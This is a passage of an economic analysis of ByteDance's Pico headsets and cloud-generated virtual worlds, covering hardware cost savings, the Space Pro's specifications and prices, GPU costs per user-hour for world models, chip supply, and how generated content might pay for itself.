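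The saving depends on the price of memory. The calculation starts from Wellsenn's figure of $400 for the headset's components and assumes that Meta pays roughly what Apple pays per gigabyte of memory. For August, it uses a price of $16.25 per gigabyte, the bottom of the range implied by TrendForce's estimate.

| | Before the surge | Spring 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory price per gigabyte | $3.25 | $10 | $16.25 |
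| Saving on the processor | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Saving on 4 GB of memory | $13 | $40 | $65 |
| Total saving | $63 | $90 | $115 |
| Component cost before the change | $400 | $454 | $504 |
| Saving as a share of component cost | 16% | 20% | 23% |
| Retail price | $500 | $600 | $600 |
| Saving as a share of retail price | 13% | 15% | 19% |

Memory prices have risen since Wellsenn made its estimates, which almost doubles the saving and strengthens the case for a simpler headset. But a saving of $90 to $115 would do little more than cancel Meta's April price increase, so the streaming headset would cost about as much as an ordinary Quest 3 did at the beginning of the year.

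The saving depends a good deal on the assumed processor price of $40. Wellsenn's *Meta Quest 2 VR一体机拆解及BOM清单报告* (李 and 何) estimated that the older and much slower processor in the Quest 2 cost about $80, or 29 percent of that headset's hardware cost. The newer chip has more than twice the graphics power and costs only $10 more. If the manufacturer used the older chip at $80, the saving at August's memory prices would shrink from $115 to $75. To get anywhere near $40, ByteDance would probably have to adapt a chip made in large numbers for other products to handle a headset's many cameras, or design its own, which would add development costs that a bill of materials leaves out.

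A headset that streams everything could also save on storage, because it might need only 128 gigabytes instead of the current Quest 3's 512. At Apple's old price, the difference would have cost about $20. In August, IDC said that memory and storage costs had risen by more than 300 percent in a year, which would raise that to about $80. The table still uses the storage cost from 2023, when the cheapest Quest 3 had 128 gigabytes, so the current model's components cost more than the $504 shown for August, and the saving is a somewhat smaller share of the total.

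The saving looks largest relative to price on the cheapest headset, the Quest 3S, which has the same processor and amount of memory as the Quest 3. The version with less storage costs $350. A saving of $115 would be a third of that, and would cut the price to about $235 if Meta passed all of it on to customers. UploadVR judged that Meta was probably making no profit on the cheapest Quest 3 in 2023, so a manufacturer in that position might use some of the saving to reduce its losses.

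The buyer would also lose an ordinary headset's ability to work when the internet connection is poor or after its maker closes an online service. A streaming headset with a weak processor couldn't run most of the games and applications Pico already offers, unless ByteDance ran those on servers too.

### The Space Pro's hardware and price

Pico went almost the opposite way with the headset it launched in December. The Space Pro's main processor is Qualcomm's flagship headset chip, which Skarredghost calls the Snapdragon Reality Elite. According to Pico's developer page, the chip's graphics performance is 127 percent higher than that of the Quest 3's chip, and its general computing performance is 133 percent higher. The headset has 16 gigabytes of memory, twice as much as the Quest 3, and 256 or 512 gigabytes of storage. At $16.25 per gigabyte, the memory would cost $260, compared with $52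 before the surge. Pico probably chose 16 gigabytes when memory was still cheap.

Pico moved the chips, storage and battery into a separate compute unit, and 辛 reports that only the displays, lenses, sensors and audio parts remain in the headset. The headset weighs 264 grams without its cable, and the compute unit weighs 390 grams. The two micro-OLED displays each measure 1.35 inches and have 3,840 by 3,552 pixels. The frame is made of a magnesium-aluminium alloy and has a carbon-fibre front cover.

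Pico has already moved nearly all the hardware that cloud generation could shrink from the headset to a box in the wearer's pocket. Streaming might make that box smaller, but it wouldn't make the headset noticeably lighter. Some form of the box would also have to stay, because it contains the Luna chip that processes the camera images.

| Version | 256 GB | 512 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory price | 13,499 yuan | 14,999 yuan |
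| Regular price | 15,999 yuan | 17,499 yuan |
| Business version | 25,000 yuan | 26,000 yuan |

The regular price of the smaller version is about $2,400, according to Hayden (2026) in *Pico's Vision Pro Competitor Launches Outside of China Next Year*, which also gives the business prices. TechNode's *ByteDance's PICO launches Space Pro headset with separate computing unit* (2026) lists the introductory prices. DoNews' *PICO 发布全新 MR 旗舰产品 PICO Space Pro，构建全新空间智能体验* reports that the lowest price, 13,499 yuan, is limited to 1,000 headsets a day for the first five days, or 5,000 at most. Even at that price, the Space Pro costs over three times as much as the previous generation, according to 钛媒体.

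Pico described the Space Pro as built "regardless of cost" (不计成本), 智东西 reports. That is partly marketing, since Li Xiaokai told reporters that the team had spent about seven months testing lens designs with one to four elements to balance optical quality and cost. He also said the Space Pro had reached new heights in each of his five Cs, one of which is cost. Given the price, he may have meant good value for money rather than a low price. 钛媒体 similarly calls the introductory price generous for the hardware and the profit margin thin.

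No one seems to have published a parts estimate for the Space Pro, but the example above allows a rough estimate of the savings. If the flagship processor costs what Wellsenn estimated for Apple's M2, replacing it with a $40 chip saves $80. Halving the memory saves another $130 at August's prices. Together they save $210, or about 1,400 yuan, which is 9 percent of the regular price. Pico's introductory discount of 2,500 yuan is almost twice as large. The flagship chip may well cost more than the M2 did, but even if it cost twice as much, the total saving would be only 14 percent of the regular price.

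### Does the Space Pro contradict the plan?

The hardware seems hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's account. A company that expected servers to draw its virtual worlds would have little reason to pay for the fastest headset processor available and 16 gigabytes of memory during a shortage. According to 钛媒体, Li said that a single-purpose headset would have been easier to make, but a general-purpose device has to handle office work, films, entertainment and creative work equally well, so its hardware can't have a weak point. His explanation doesn't involve the cloud. Someone editing documents on several virtual screens needs sharp displays and a processor that responds immediately, but gains nothing from a world model.

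But ByteDance might also use the Space Pro to develop generated content before it builds a cheaper headset. 钛媒体 describes the device as the company's most direct way to test Zhang Yiming's plans for world models, with the headset tracking the wearer and drawing for both eyes while Volcano Engine supplies computing power from the cloud. With a headset powerful enough to draw scenes itself, engineers could compare drawing them on the device, on a server or partly on each, and find out how much local processing a cheaper headset would need.

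This explanation is plausible, but it comes from commentators. Pico also favored powerful hardware years before the model in Bloomberg's report, and its business customers may want such hardware too. Li said that Pico had about 13,000 business customers and was working with more than 160 robotics companies, and that this robotics work had grown about tenfold since 2025. The business version costs 56 percent more than the consumer one, so business sales could be profitable even if the consumer version earns very little.

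Removing the Space Pro's processor also wouldn't be enough to make it cheap. The displays and lenses would keep the price high, as Wellsenn's figures for the Vision Pro show. If ByteDance makes a cheap headset for generated worlds, it will probably have LCD panels, a plastic shell and 4 to 8 gigabytes of memory, and be more like a Quest 3S than a Space Pro. ByteDance could test its content on the Space Pro, but it would still have to check that the content looked good enough on the cheap headset.

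Pico doesn't appear to have announced a cheaper headset or one that depends on the cloud. The closest statements about a simpler device concern glasses. Li told 智东西 that ByteDance's AI glasses were still in early research. In the group interview that 钛媒体 reports, he said that glasses can't yet provide an immersive story or a detailed sense of the space around the wearer, and that Pico is still looking for a way to reach the mass market.

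## What it costs to generate worlds on servers

Making a simpler headset saves ByteDance money once, but generating a world for its wearer costs money for every hour of use. At $2 an hour, that cost would cancel a hardware saving of $150 after 75 hours. With the models and chips of late 2026, a company that owns its chips could generate a small flat picture for about $2 an hour. A sharp picture for each eye would cost several times as much.

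An ordinary headset has almost no running costs. Even the Space Pro uses less than a cent's worth of electricity in an hour.

### Why each user needs a separate stream

A server can send the same finished film to a million people, but it has to generate an interactive world separately for each user throughout the session, because the world depends on what that user does. Users can start from the same opening scene, but their pictures differ from the first step. Even two people in the same generated room need separate streams, because the model generates each person's view of the room.

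Cloud gaming also needs a stream for each player, but drawing a game often takes only part of a large chip, so several players can share one. Microsoft designed the chip in its Xbox Series X so that a server could use it to run four games for the older Xbox One S at once. World models leave much less room for sharing. Li and Chen (2026), in *Stateful Worlds, Stateless Elasticity*, measured Matrix-Game 2.0 on an Nvidia RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. The card took 376 milliseconds to generate 12 frames, which last 400 milliseconds at 30 frames per second. Its memory could hold four or five sessions, but generating frames for a single user took up 94 percent of its time.

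Users can share a chip if they accept more delay. *TurboServe* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese video company Shengshu Technology in which each chip generates the next piece of video for several users together. When the researchers replayed real demand on eight H100s with ordinary scheduling, the longest wait for a piece was 0.71 seconds. Someone typing new instructions for a video might accept that wait, but it is several times the total delay that Bloomberg's figures imply for a headset.

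### The cost of an hour

The cost of serving one user for an hour is

cost per user-hour = hourly price of a chip × chips per user ÷ utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of paid chip time during which someone is using the service. If a chip costs $4 an hour and is idle half the time, each hour of use costs $8.

Chip prices vary a great deal depending on who is paying. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives the median prices cloud providers advertised in November 2026. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* has lower figures from the spring, calculated by a different method. SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B · Performance per Dollar* estimates the hourly cost of an H100 or a GB200 for companies that own their chips and run very large data centres, and a companion page does the same for the H200.

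| Chip | Advertised rent, November 2026 | Market index, spring 2026 | Cost to a large owner, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | $0.72 | | |
| H100 | $3.92 | $2.80 | $1.17 |
| H200 | $4.61 | | $1.22 |
| B200 | $7.99 | $3.68 | $1.86 (GB200) |

The GB200 and B200 both use Nvidia's Blackwell generation of graphics chips. ByteDance is a very large operator, so its costs are probably closer to those in the last column than to the rents, at least for chips it can buy freely.

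Combining these prices with the hardware that researchers report for real-time models gives a rough cost per user-hour. The next table uses Sarı's rents and an assumed utilisation of 50 percent.

| Model | Picture | Chips per user | Cost per hour, rented | Cost per hour, owned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix-Game 2.0 | 640 × 352 | 1 RTX 5090 | $1.44 | |
| AAPT | 736 × 416 | 1 H100 | $7.84 | $2.34 |
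| AAPT | 1280 × 720 | 8 H100s | $62.72 | $18.72 |
| World-T3 | 1280 × 704 | 1 B200 | $15.98 | $3.72 |

Lin and colleagues published the AAPT results in June 2025. *World-T3* (2026), published in October, reports 20.6 frames per second at nearly the same resolution on one B200. At the same chip prices, the cost of a 720p stream therefore fell by about four-fifths in 16 months for a company that owns its chips. It fell partly because the chip is faster and partly because the model is smaller, with 5 billion parameters instead of 8 billion.

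However, the cheaper model, World-T3, responds more slowly. It generates 12 frames at a time, which takes 0.58 seconds at its reported speed, while AAPT took 0.17 seconds to generate four. An inexpensive model can also respond quickly. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) describes another model with 5 billion parameters that generates two frames in about 70 milliseconds on a single B200, which is fast enough for the 20 frames per second in Bloomberg's report.

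#### What companies pay and charge

World-model companies have given figures from under $1 to $72 an hour, partly because some are costs and others are prices. In *Introducing Odyssey-1* (Cameron, 2025), the start-up Odyssey put its infrastructure cost at $1 to $2 per user-hour, depending on picture quality, for up to 30 frames per second from H100s. According to SemiAnalysis, renting an H100 on contract then cost $1.80 to $2.10 an hour, so Odyssey was probably using half to one chip per user. That fits with World Labs' design for RTFM, which needs one H100.

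Odyssey expected its costs to fall quickly, but chips have become more expensive since then. Contract prices for the H100 dropped to between $1.45 and $1.95 in October 2025, then rose to between $2.10 and $2.70 by April 2026. SemiAnalysis lists H100s without a contract as sold out from February to April.

Li and Chen report that Decart, which made the Minecraft imitation Oasis, charges 2 cents per second, or $72 an hour, for Oasis's successor. Yet according to a profile by Contrary Research, Decart says its software has cut the cost of generating video from hundreds of dollars an hour to cents. Decart may be charging far more than it pays, or the lower figure may be for a smaller model. Without knowing which, it is hard to estimate ByteDance's costs from either figure.

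In China, the start-up 形界智能 charges 0.01 yuan per second, or 36 yuan ($5.40) an hour, for its real-time model Rise, according to 极客公园's *形界智能* (2026). Rise responds in about 500 milliseconds. The company was three months old when it set the price and may be selling below cost to attract customers.

ByteDance's own prices for Seedance are much higher, although they are for clips made offline. When ByteDance launched Seedance 1.0 Pro in June 2025, a five-second clip at 1080p cost 3.67 yuan. An hour of such clips would cost 2,642 yuan, or about $400 at the current exchange rate. Later versions have their own prices, so this is only a reference point. An offline model can spend minutes on a few seconds of video, which a real-time model can't. The customer can also show the clip to any number of people without paying to generate it again.

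### When the hardware saving runs out

Dividing the hardware saving by the cost per user-hour gives the number of hours a headset can stream before the servers have cost more than the simpler hardware saved:

$150 ÷ $2 per hour = 75 hours.

Someone who used the headset for half an hour a day would reach that point after five months. The $150 is also a high estimate, because it is about what Meta paid for all the chips in a Quest 3, including memory and storage. The more realistic saving of $115 would cover 58 hours of use.

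A headset would need a better picture than one flat 720p stream. The next table scales up the $3.72 cost of such a stream on a chip the company owns, assuming that the cost rises in proportion to the number of pixels.

| Picture | Chips per user | Cost per hour | How long $150 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flat 720p picture | 1 | $3.72 | 40 hours |
| A 720p picture for each eye | 2 | $7.44 | 20 hours |
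| A view for each eye that is sharp only where the wearer looks | 4 | $14.88 | 10 hours |
| Both of the Space Pro's displays at full resolution | 30 | $111.60 | 80 minutes |

The true cost could be higher or lower. When Lin and colleagues tripled the number of pixels, they needed eight times as many chips. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), about a world model for testing self-driving cars, reports that one GB300 chip can generate a single camera's view at 30 frames per second, but that the version for several cameras needs more than one chip. To lower the cost, a server could generate a small picture and enlarge it with a lighter model. The headset could also produce the second eye's view itself, but it would need a better chip.

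Generation will probably keep getting cheaper. *MoWorld* (2026) reports an average cost 30 to 50 percent that of existing world models. If the cost fell to a tenth of today's, the eye-tracked view would cost about $1.50 an hour, and the $150 ByteDance saves on each headset would cover 100 hours. Frequent users would still exceed that within a few months.

A cheaper headset is therefore a poor reason to generate worlds on servers. If ByteDance only wanted to sell headsets with weak processors, it could stream ordinary games and let several players share each chip. To justify their cost, generated worlds have to offer something that customers will pay for and can't get from a game engine.

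### Evening peaks and nearby servers

People would probably use headsets mostly in the evening, and ByteDance would need enough chips for the busiest hour. If the number of people online in that hour were three times the average for the day, and the chips did nothing else, utilisation would be 33 percent. At that utilisation, a flat 720p stream would cost $5.58 an hour instead of $3.72.

ByteDance has an advantage over a start-up that only sells worlds, because it could use idle chips at night to train models or make offline Seedance clips, work that can be done at any time. A company that rents its chips can return some when demand falls. In tests on real demand at Shengshu, Jiang and colleagues reduced total cost by an average of 37 percent by adjusting the number of chips and moving users between them. Crusoe (2026), a cloud company, says its customer Odyssey would have paid up to 4.4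 times as much if it had committed to its peak capacity. But that figure comes from the seller and is for training and data processing.

Moving a user to another chip is harder with a world model than with a website, because the chip holds the recent history of that user's world. In Matrix-Game 2.0, about three-quarters of this data changes with every generation step. Li and Chen moved the full 1.67 gigabytes between two chips in the same server in 19 milliseconds, without changing a single bit. An operator could use this to gather the remaining users on fewer chips late at night and free the others. But the new chip must have the same architecture for the world to continue exactly as before, so a data centre with both Nvidia and Chinese chips would have to treat the two kinds as separate pools.

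A session costs less to run while the wearer is away. *Persistent Computational State* (2026) describes software that moves inactive sessions out of a chip's memory, so a wearer who takes off the headset for ten minutes doesn't have to occupy a chip. The saving ends when the wearer returns, because each chip can still generate for only one user at a time.

Companies also reduce demand by limiting how long sessions last. Oasis had a million users in its first three days, but each session ended after five minutes, and Google's Project Genie stops after 60 seconds. These limits keep costs predictable, but few people would buy a headset for worlds that end after a minute.

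The servers also need to be fairly close to users to keep delays short, so ByteDance could not easily use chips in Europe to cover the evening peak in China. The peaks in different Chinese cities largely coincide because all of China uses one official time.

Splitting the service among many cities also increases the number of spare chips it needs. If users come and go independently, the number online varies by roughly the square root of its average. A site that averages 100 users at the busiest hour would need about 30 percent more chips than those users require to cover nearly all the variation, while a site that averages 10,000 would need only about 3 percent more. ByteDance would probably do best to start with a few large sites near the biggest cities.

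### ByteDance's money and chips

ByteDance can afford to start generating worlds on servers. Its cloud business, Volcano Engine, already sells AI models and computing to other companies, so it has servers, engineers and customers for a world model. According to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*, revenue rose by about 30 percent in the first half of 2026, but profit fell slightly because of the investment in AI. 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026) puts the profit margin at about 16.7 percent, down from 26 percent in 2023.

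Feng (2026) reports in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* that ByteDance raised its planned capital spending for 2026 by at least 25 percent in May. In December 2025, the Financial Times had reported a plan of 160 billion yuan. If Feng's sources started from the same figure, the new total is at least 200 billion yuan, or about $30 billion. Some of the increase covers higher memory prices and adds no computing power.

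ByteDance then arranged to borrow almost the same amount. Banks offered so much that it could enlarge the loan to $29.6 billion, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026). 字母榜 adds that nearly 30 banks took part, that ByteDance put up no collateral, and that the loan runs for three years with an option to extend it to five. Because the loan would come due within five years, a project that took ten years to pay off would need other money too.

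ByteDance uses about 20 percent of China's data-centre capacity, most of it leased from other operators, according to SemiAnalysis figures in ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026). China's total is more than 24 gigawatts, so ByteDance uses nearly 5 gigawatts.

If all two million of Pico's individual users spent an hour a day in generated worlds, about 83,000 would be online at once on average, and 250,000 at a peak three times as high. With one chip per user, at roughly 2 kilowatts each including cooling, the peak would require about 500 megawatts, or a tenth of ByteDance's capacity. Four chips per user would require 40 percent. Unlike a video app, a generated world needs more computing for every additional user. ByteDance could easily serve the first few thousand buyers of the Space Pro, but it could not serve even 20 million people unless generation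 took much less computing.

Other parts of the company also want those chips. A chip running a language model such as Doubao's can answer many people at once, so such an expensive service may need Zhang Yiming's personal backing to get enough computing capacity.

#### Nvidia, Chinese chips and ByteDance's own

The supply of chips may constrain ByteDance more than money. The United States has restricted sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for the H200 case by case, but it still barred sales of Blackwell chips such as the B200. The cheapest 720p streams run on Blackwell chips, so ByteDance may not be able to match their cost in China.

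On paper, a B200 does about 2.3 times as much computation per second as an H200, so a stream that needs one B200 would need two or three H200s. If three H200s worked together without losses, the stream would cost about $7.30 per user-hour on chips the company owns, instead of $3.72. ByteDance could use newer chips in a country where Nvidia may sell them, but data would take more than 40 milliseconds to travel from Beijing to Malaysia and back. That delay would not be a problem for Seedance clips generated offline.

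Feng reports that ByteDance is giving Chinese chips a larger share of its budget, both to reduce the political risk and because Beijing wants it to. Liu (2026), in *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance’s AI billions?*, quoted analysts who expected some of the smaller Chinese manufacturers to benefit, above all Iluvatar CoreX. MoWorld offers some evidence that such a switch could work for world models. It runs at up to 50 frames per second on neural processing units, which are chips designed for AI, and its developers say it doesn't need high-end graphics processors. Huawei's Ascend chips belong to the same broad class. But software written for one kind of chip often runs badly on another, so ByteDance would have to adapt its model for each.

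ByteDance may also make its own chip. In February 2026 Reuters reported that the company was designing one to run AI models and discussing production with Samsung. ByteDance called the information inaccurate without elaborating. A chip designed for ByteDance's video models could lower the cost per hour considerably, but it would need the same scarce memory as other AI chips.

### Who could pay

Subscriptions would be the simplest way to charge, but heavy users would cost more to serve than they pay. A $20 monthly subscription would cover about five hours of a flat 720p stream, at $3.72 an hour, or less than an hour and a half of the eye-tracked view. ByteDance would have to limit hours or count on most subscribers using only a few.

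Charging by the second, as Decart and 形界智能 do, avoids that risk but makes people aware of the price whenever they put on the headset. It suits companies better than consumers, since a Pico business customer might pay $15 for an hour of realistic safety training if the alternative was to hire an instructor and close a production line.

ByteDance earns much of its money from advertising, but advertising would hardly cover the cost. At $10 for every thousand views, a typical price online, the company would have to show 200 advertisements an hour to earn $2. It could charge more for an advertisement that people can walk around in, but probably not 20 times as much.

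ByteDance could instead fund the service from its other businesses as an investment. If two million people used a flat 720p stream for an hour a day at $3.72 an hour, it would cost $2.7 billion a year, or about 7 percent of ByteDance's profit at the rate of the first half of 2026. ByteDance could afford that for a few years, but 20 million users would cost $27 billion a year. 字母榜 points out that language models already have paying customers, while world models are still far from making money. It warns that ByteDance could spend heavily for little return, as Meta did with the metaverse.

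Pico has not said how it will charge for Seedance Space. At the launch it published no price for generating videos in its PICO Story app or the professional version, and ByteDance did not announce a way for other companies to use the model, as Lignel reports. Pico could more easily give away videos than interactive worlds, because many people can watch the same video. At Seedance 1.0 Pro's price, 20 minutes of flat video would cost about $130 to generate, or 1.3 cents per viewer if 10,000 people watched it. If each of them instead spent 20 minutes in a flat interactive world, the servers would cost about $12,400 in total.

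In a live stream, one performer could control a generated world while thousands of people watched from inside it, able to look around but not change anything. Covering 180 degrees for both eyes at the Space Pro's full sharpness would take about 110 chips and cost roughly $410 an hour, or about 4 cents an hour for each of 10,000 viewers. ByteDance already makes money from live streams on Douyin.

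## Content and distribution

A film or live stream costs little per viewer if thousands of people watch it, but Pico has few viewers. Weak headset sales are usually blamed on a vicious circle in which few people buy headsets, so developers earn little and make few apps, which puts off more buyers. 旧叔笔谈's *头显寒冬，PICO回春* (2026), a commentary on the Space Pro's launch, describes Apple as stuck in this circle, with only about 1,200 Vision Pro apps by March 2026 and fewer new ones arriving each month. ByteDance hopes to break out by generating things to watch instead of waiting for developers to make them. Content takes up three of Li Xiaokai's five Cs, ahead of comfort and cost, and 智东西 says Pico aims to solve the industry's old problem that "VR has no content".

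Pico does have a lot of content, though. 辛 counts more than 900 games and apps for its headsets, and owners can also watch the film library of the Chinese streaming service iQIYI on a large virtual screen. In April 2023 Pico's Leland Hedges said that its video app had more than 600 free items, according to Movies Games and Tech's *TechInterview* (2023). Pico probably doesn't have enough that is clearly better in a headset than on a television, and good enough to make the owner put the headset on again next week. Generation can supply more video, but that may not be enough. 旧叔笔谈 also points out that generated video only gives people something to watch, while office work, games and everyday apps still depend on developers.

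### Short dramas, live streams and games

Bloomberg's sources named three uses for the interactive model: live streams, short dramas and games. Short dramas hardly need it.

A short drama is a serial in very short episodes, made mainly for phones. Viewers expect the same characters in each episode and want to talk with each other about the same twists, and the makers want to check every shot before release. Finished video suits these needs well. A model that improvised the story for each viewer would make them harder to meet, and ByteDance would have to pay for servers to generate the story at every viewing.

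Viewers can influence the plot even without a real-time model. 快科技's *《三体：审判前夜》上架Steam* (2026) describes a forthcoming game based on the science-fiction series *The Three-Body Problem*, with more than 300 minutes of material and several storylines and endings. AI generated all the story scenes in advance, so the game runs on a PC with 4 gigabytes of memory. But the number of scenes grows quickly with each choice. Five two-way choices require 63 scenes if no branches rejoin, and each viewer sees only six of them.

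A drama needs an interactive model only when viewers can do something the writers didn't foresee, such as asking a character an unexpected question. Li seems to want this eventually. He told reporters that the Space Pro should let people walk into a story and interact with it instead of watching from outside, according to 钛媒体. The videos from Seedance Space surround the viewer but don't respond to what the viewer does.

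In a live stream, everyone has to see the same event at nearly the same moment, and the host has to be able to respond to the audience, so video made in advance can provide only the scenery. If the host is the only person who can change the world, one generated stream can serve the whole audience. If viewers can also walk around and touch things, the servers have to keep their separate views consistent, so that a vase one viewer breaks is broken for everyone.

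The shared version costs much less per viewer, but only for popular hosts. Hedges said that Pico's live events in 2023 ranged from one by the DJ Calvin Harris to one by a woman streaming from home to four people. At roughly $410 an hour, a sharp 180-degree stream for four people would cost more than $100 an hour per viewer.

Games are the hardest of the three because they need rules and memory. A key that opens a door has to open it every time, and a player's score and possessions have to last for hours. Finished video can offer a player little more than a choice of branches. A world model can respond to any action, but it has no reliable place to store a score, and even Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for at most two minutes. Ordinary software could track the rules while the model generates the picture. Matrix-Game 4.0 partly does this, since its model paints over a rough scene from a game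 engine.

ByteDance can also create content without a world model. An AI system can write the code for a small game and build its objects, and the headset can run the game like any other. Pico launched a tool for this in December.

### The tools

With the tool, called Pico CLI, a developer types instructions in ordinary language and an AI coding agent produces 3D models and small apps. According to Pico's developer page, the tool works with the agent a developer already uses and covers every step from project setup to release. The result is an ordinary program, so a generated puzzle can record which pieces the player has moved. However, the headset has to draw the program's graphics, which again requires a capable chip.

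Pico Story is the consumer app. Lignel lists three uses: generating a scene from a sentence, turning real footage into a new world, and converting classic films into immersive versions. 钛媒体 reports that at the launch Pico also showed an immersive video made from an old photograph. Family photographs may be a good use of the technology, because they matter to their owner even if nobody else wants to see them, and Pico doesn't need to find an audience or a professional maker for them.

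Pico Story Studio is a desktop program for professionals. 凤凰网科技 reports that it manages source material, generates several clips, helps the user edit them together and previews the result in a headset. Editing matters because the clips are short. In ByteDance's creation tool 小云雀, Seedance 2.5 can extend a 30-second clip to 90 seconds at most, according to 爱范儿's *马斯克要用AI打造《奥德赛》电影，我用小云雀Seedance 2.5提前实现了* (2026). If Seedance Space has the same limit, a 20-minute film needs at least 14 clips. Faces and rooms have to match from clip to clip, as in a flat film, but in virtual reality their apparent size and distance must match too, or a character might seem to grow or shrink at a cut.

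### The launch catalogue

Pico promised more than 3,000 minutes (50 hours) of generated video for the launch and at least one more hour every day. Lignel writes that the videos were available on the first day, while 辛 gives the figure as an expectation. The videos include nature, science fiction, history, music and short dramas. If Pico divided the daily hour equally among these five kinds, someone who only liked science fiction would get 12 new minutes a day.

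Most of the famous names at the launch don't belong to the generated catalogue.

| Title | Partner | What it is | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *万妖图录传*, *谁让这个文盲修仙的*, *风水天师* | Short-drama makers | 180-degree stories made with Seedance Space | Part of the launch offering |
| *三体·二向箔危机* | Three-Body Universe | 360-degree film | Announced |
| *Planet Earth III* | BBC Studios | Filmed series with "enhanced" viewing | Announced |
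| *Black Mirror* | Banijay Rights | Interactive virtual-reality experience | Planned |

辛 lists the *Three-Body* film separately from the generated videos. Pico and Three-Body Universe are co-producing it, with Lu Beike directing, according to IT之家's *三体宇宙联合 PICO* (2026). The film's title refers to a weapon in the novels that flattens three-dimensional space into two dimensions, which should suit a headset. It is unclear how much of the film AI will generate. *Planet Earth III* is a conventional nature series, and Pico hasn't explained what the enhancement involves.

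Reports differ on Pico's plans for *Black Mirror*. 凤凰网科技 writes that Pico will turn the series into virtual reality, which could mean converting the episodes. 辛 describes the project as part of a new game partnership with Banijay Rights that will combine the world of the series with interactive play. 辛's account is more specific and probably more accurate. If so, Pico's best-known drama title will need rules and memory, which a generated film can't provide.

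### What a generated film costs

According to 李's report from the launch, ByteDance said that a 20-minute film costs one fifteenth as much to make with Seedance Space as with conventional filming and computer graphics, and takes one fifth as long. Lignel notes that the presenters gave no breakdown or independent figures.

A model can generate a battle between dragons for about the same price as a conversation in a kitchen. The battle is extremely expensive to make with computer graphics, but filming the conversation with a stereoscopic camera might cost very little. The claimed savings are therefore easy to believe for spectacular scenes but doubtful for quiet ones.

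The two fractions also imply that a good deal of human work remains. If the total cost falls to a fifteenth and the time to a fifth, spending per week falls only to a third. Server time is probably not the main expense, because even a maker who discarded nine out of ten takes would spend only about $1,300 to generate 20 finished minutes of flat video at Seedance 1.0 Pro's price. Immersive video has more pixels and presumably costs more, but most of the remaining budget probably goes to people who write, choose, correct and edit.

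Two members of 爱范儿's staff spent 12 days making a flat short film in the style of *Dune* with Seedance 2.5 and OpenAI's coding agent Codex (*用 Seedance 2.5 拍《沙丘 3》，我们替你把 AI 短片的坑全都踩过了*, 2026). That is 24 days of work for one person. If a 20-minute immersive film took the same effort, Pico would need three films a day to supply its promised hour, which would require 72 people working every day of the year. ByteDance can easily pay 72 people, but making the films would still take far more work than the one-sentence creation that Pico advertises to consumers.

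### Douyin and TikTok

ByteDance could use Douyin and TikTok to help Pico, and few other headset makers have anything like them. Douyin could show flat excerpts of immersive films to people likely to enjoy them, and sell them the full version. ByteDance also has a connection to the people who make such films. Nearly everyone in the short-drama business was using Seedance 2.0, according to 钛媒体's *Seedance 2.5，要给机器人打工了*, and a week after its release users were queuing for more than ten hours a day. These filmmakers would have little to learn before trying Seedance Space, although they would have to rethink their camera work.

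Viewers' habits will be harder to transfer. People open Douyin in spare moments, often on a bus or in bed, and swipe a video away within seconds if it bores them. Space Pro owners have to fetch the headset and its compute unit, put the headset on and stop looking at their phone. Few people will do that for a one-minute video. The rapid cuts that hold attention on a small screen would also be unpleasant in a headset, because each cut replaces everything the viewer sees.

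Scenes made in Pico Story are also hard to share. Much of Douyin's appeal comes from sending a video to a friend, who can watch it at once. A friend who doesn't have a headset can't see a scene's depth, and a flat excerpt looks like any other AI video. Advertising on Douyin has the same problem, because it can't show the depth that buyers would be paying for.

Recommendation would also work less well at first. Douyin learns which videos people like from a huge number of views, while a new film on Pico might get only a few hundred. ByteDance could use what it knows about a person from Douyin, if the rules on personal data allow it, but a history of watching nature videos doesn't show whether someone wants a lion to walk past at arm's length. Guo Tao's doubt about whether ByteDance's skill with flat feeds carries over to three-dimensional generation also applies to recommendation.

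Pico's past is the best evidence that ByteDance has more trouble keeping users than reaching buyers. ByteDance already owned Douyin when it spent heavily on marketing Pico headsets, and many buyers stopped using them. Li appears to recognise this problem. 钛媒体 reports that he gave no sales target after the launch but said the team cared about whether buyers would keep using the headset.

TikTok can do even less for now, because the Space Pro won't go on sale outside China until 2027. TechRadar's *Pico's next XR headset could be lighter and smaller than ever*, written before the launch, noted that Pico sold headsets in Britain and several other places but not in the United States. Unless that changes, American users who see excerpts on TikTok won't be able to buy a Pico headset there.

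### What creators could earn

Pico has already bought expensive content rights and handed out subsidies. 钛媒体 writes that this never really gave it a thriving catalogue, and that it is too early to say whether cheaper production will do better. When asked how it would share revenue with creators, Pico's team did not answer directly.

Lower production costs help a small platform. Suppose a 20-minute immersive film used to cost $150,000 to make and now costs $10,000, in line with ByteDance's claim. If 10,000 people watch it, the maker breaks even at $1 per viewer instead of $15. Only the $1 price is realistic for a 20-minute film. This is the strongest economic argument for generated content on a headset, and it doesn't depend on an interactive model or a cheaper device.

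But 10,000 viewers is a lot to expect from the Space Pro in its first months. Pico limited its introductory offer to 5,000 headsets, and not every owner will watch every film. Owners of older Pico headsets could add to the audience, but Pico has tied Seedance Space closely to the new model.

The same makers can also use Seedance to make flat video more cheaply and release it to a far larger audience on Douyin. Generation lowers the cost of both flat and immersive work, so it doesn't by itself make Pico the better choice. Seedance's customers seem to be doing well without headsets. 凤凰网科技 reports that by early November, when the Space Pro was not yet on sale anywhere, half of Seedance's revenue came from abroad, and that this overseas revenue had grown almost fivefold in six months. A maker of short dramas might release each story in both forms if the immersive version took little extra work.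 Otherwise Pico will probably have to guarantee a minimum payment.

ByteDance could also commission the daily hour of video. Lignel describes the new material as "officially supervised", which suggests a similar arrangement. This would keep the catalogue growing even without outside creators, but it would repeat Pico's old policy of paying for content, at a lower price per minute.

### Copyright and film stars

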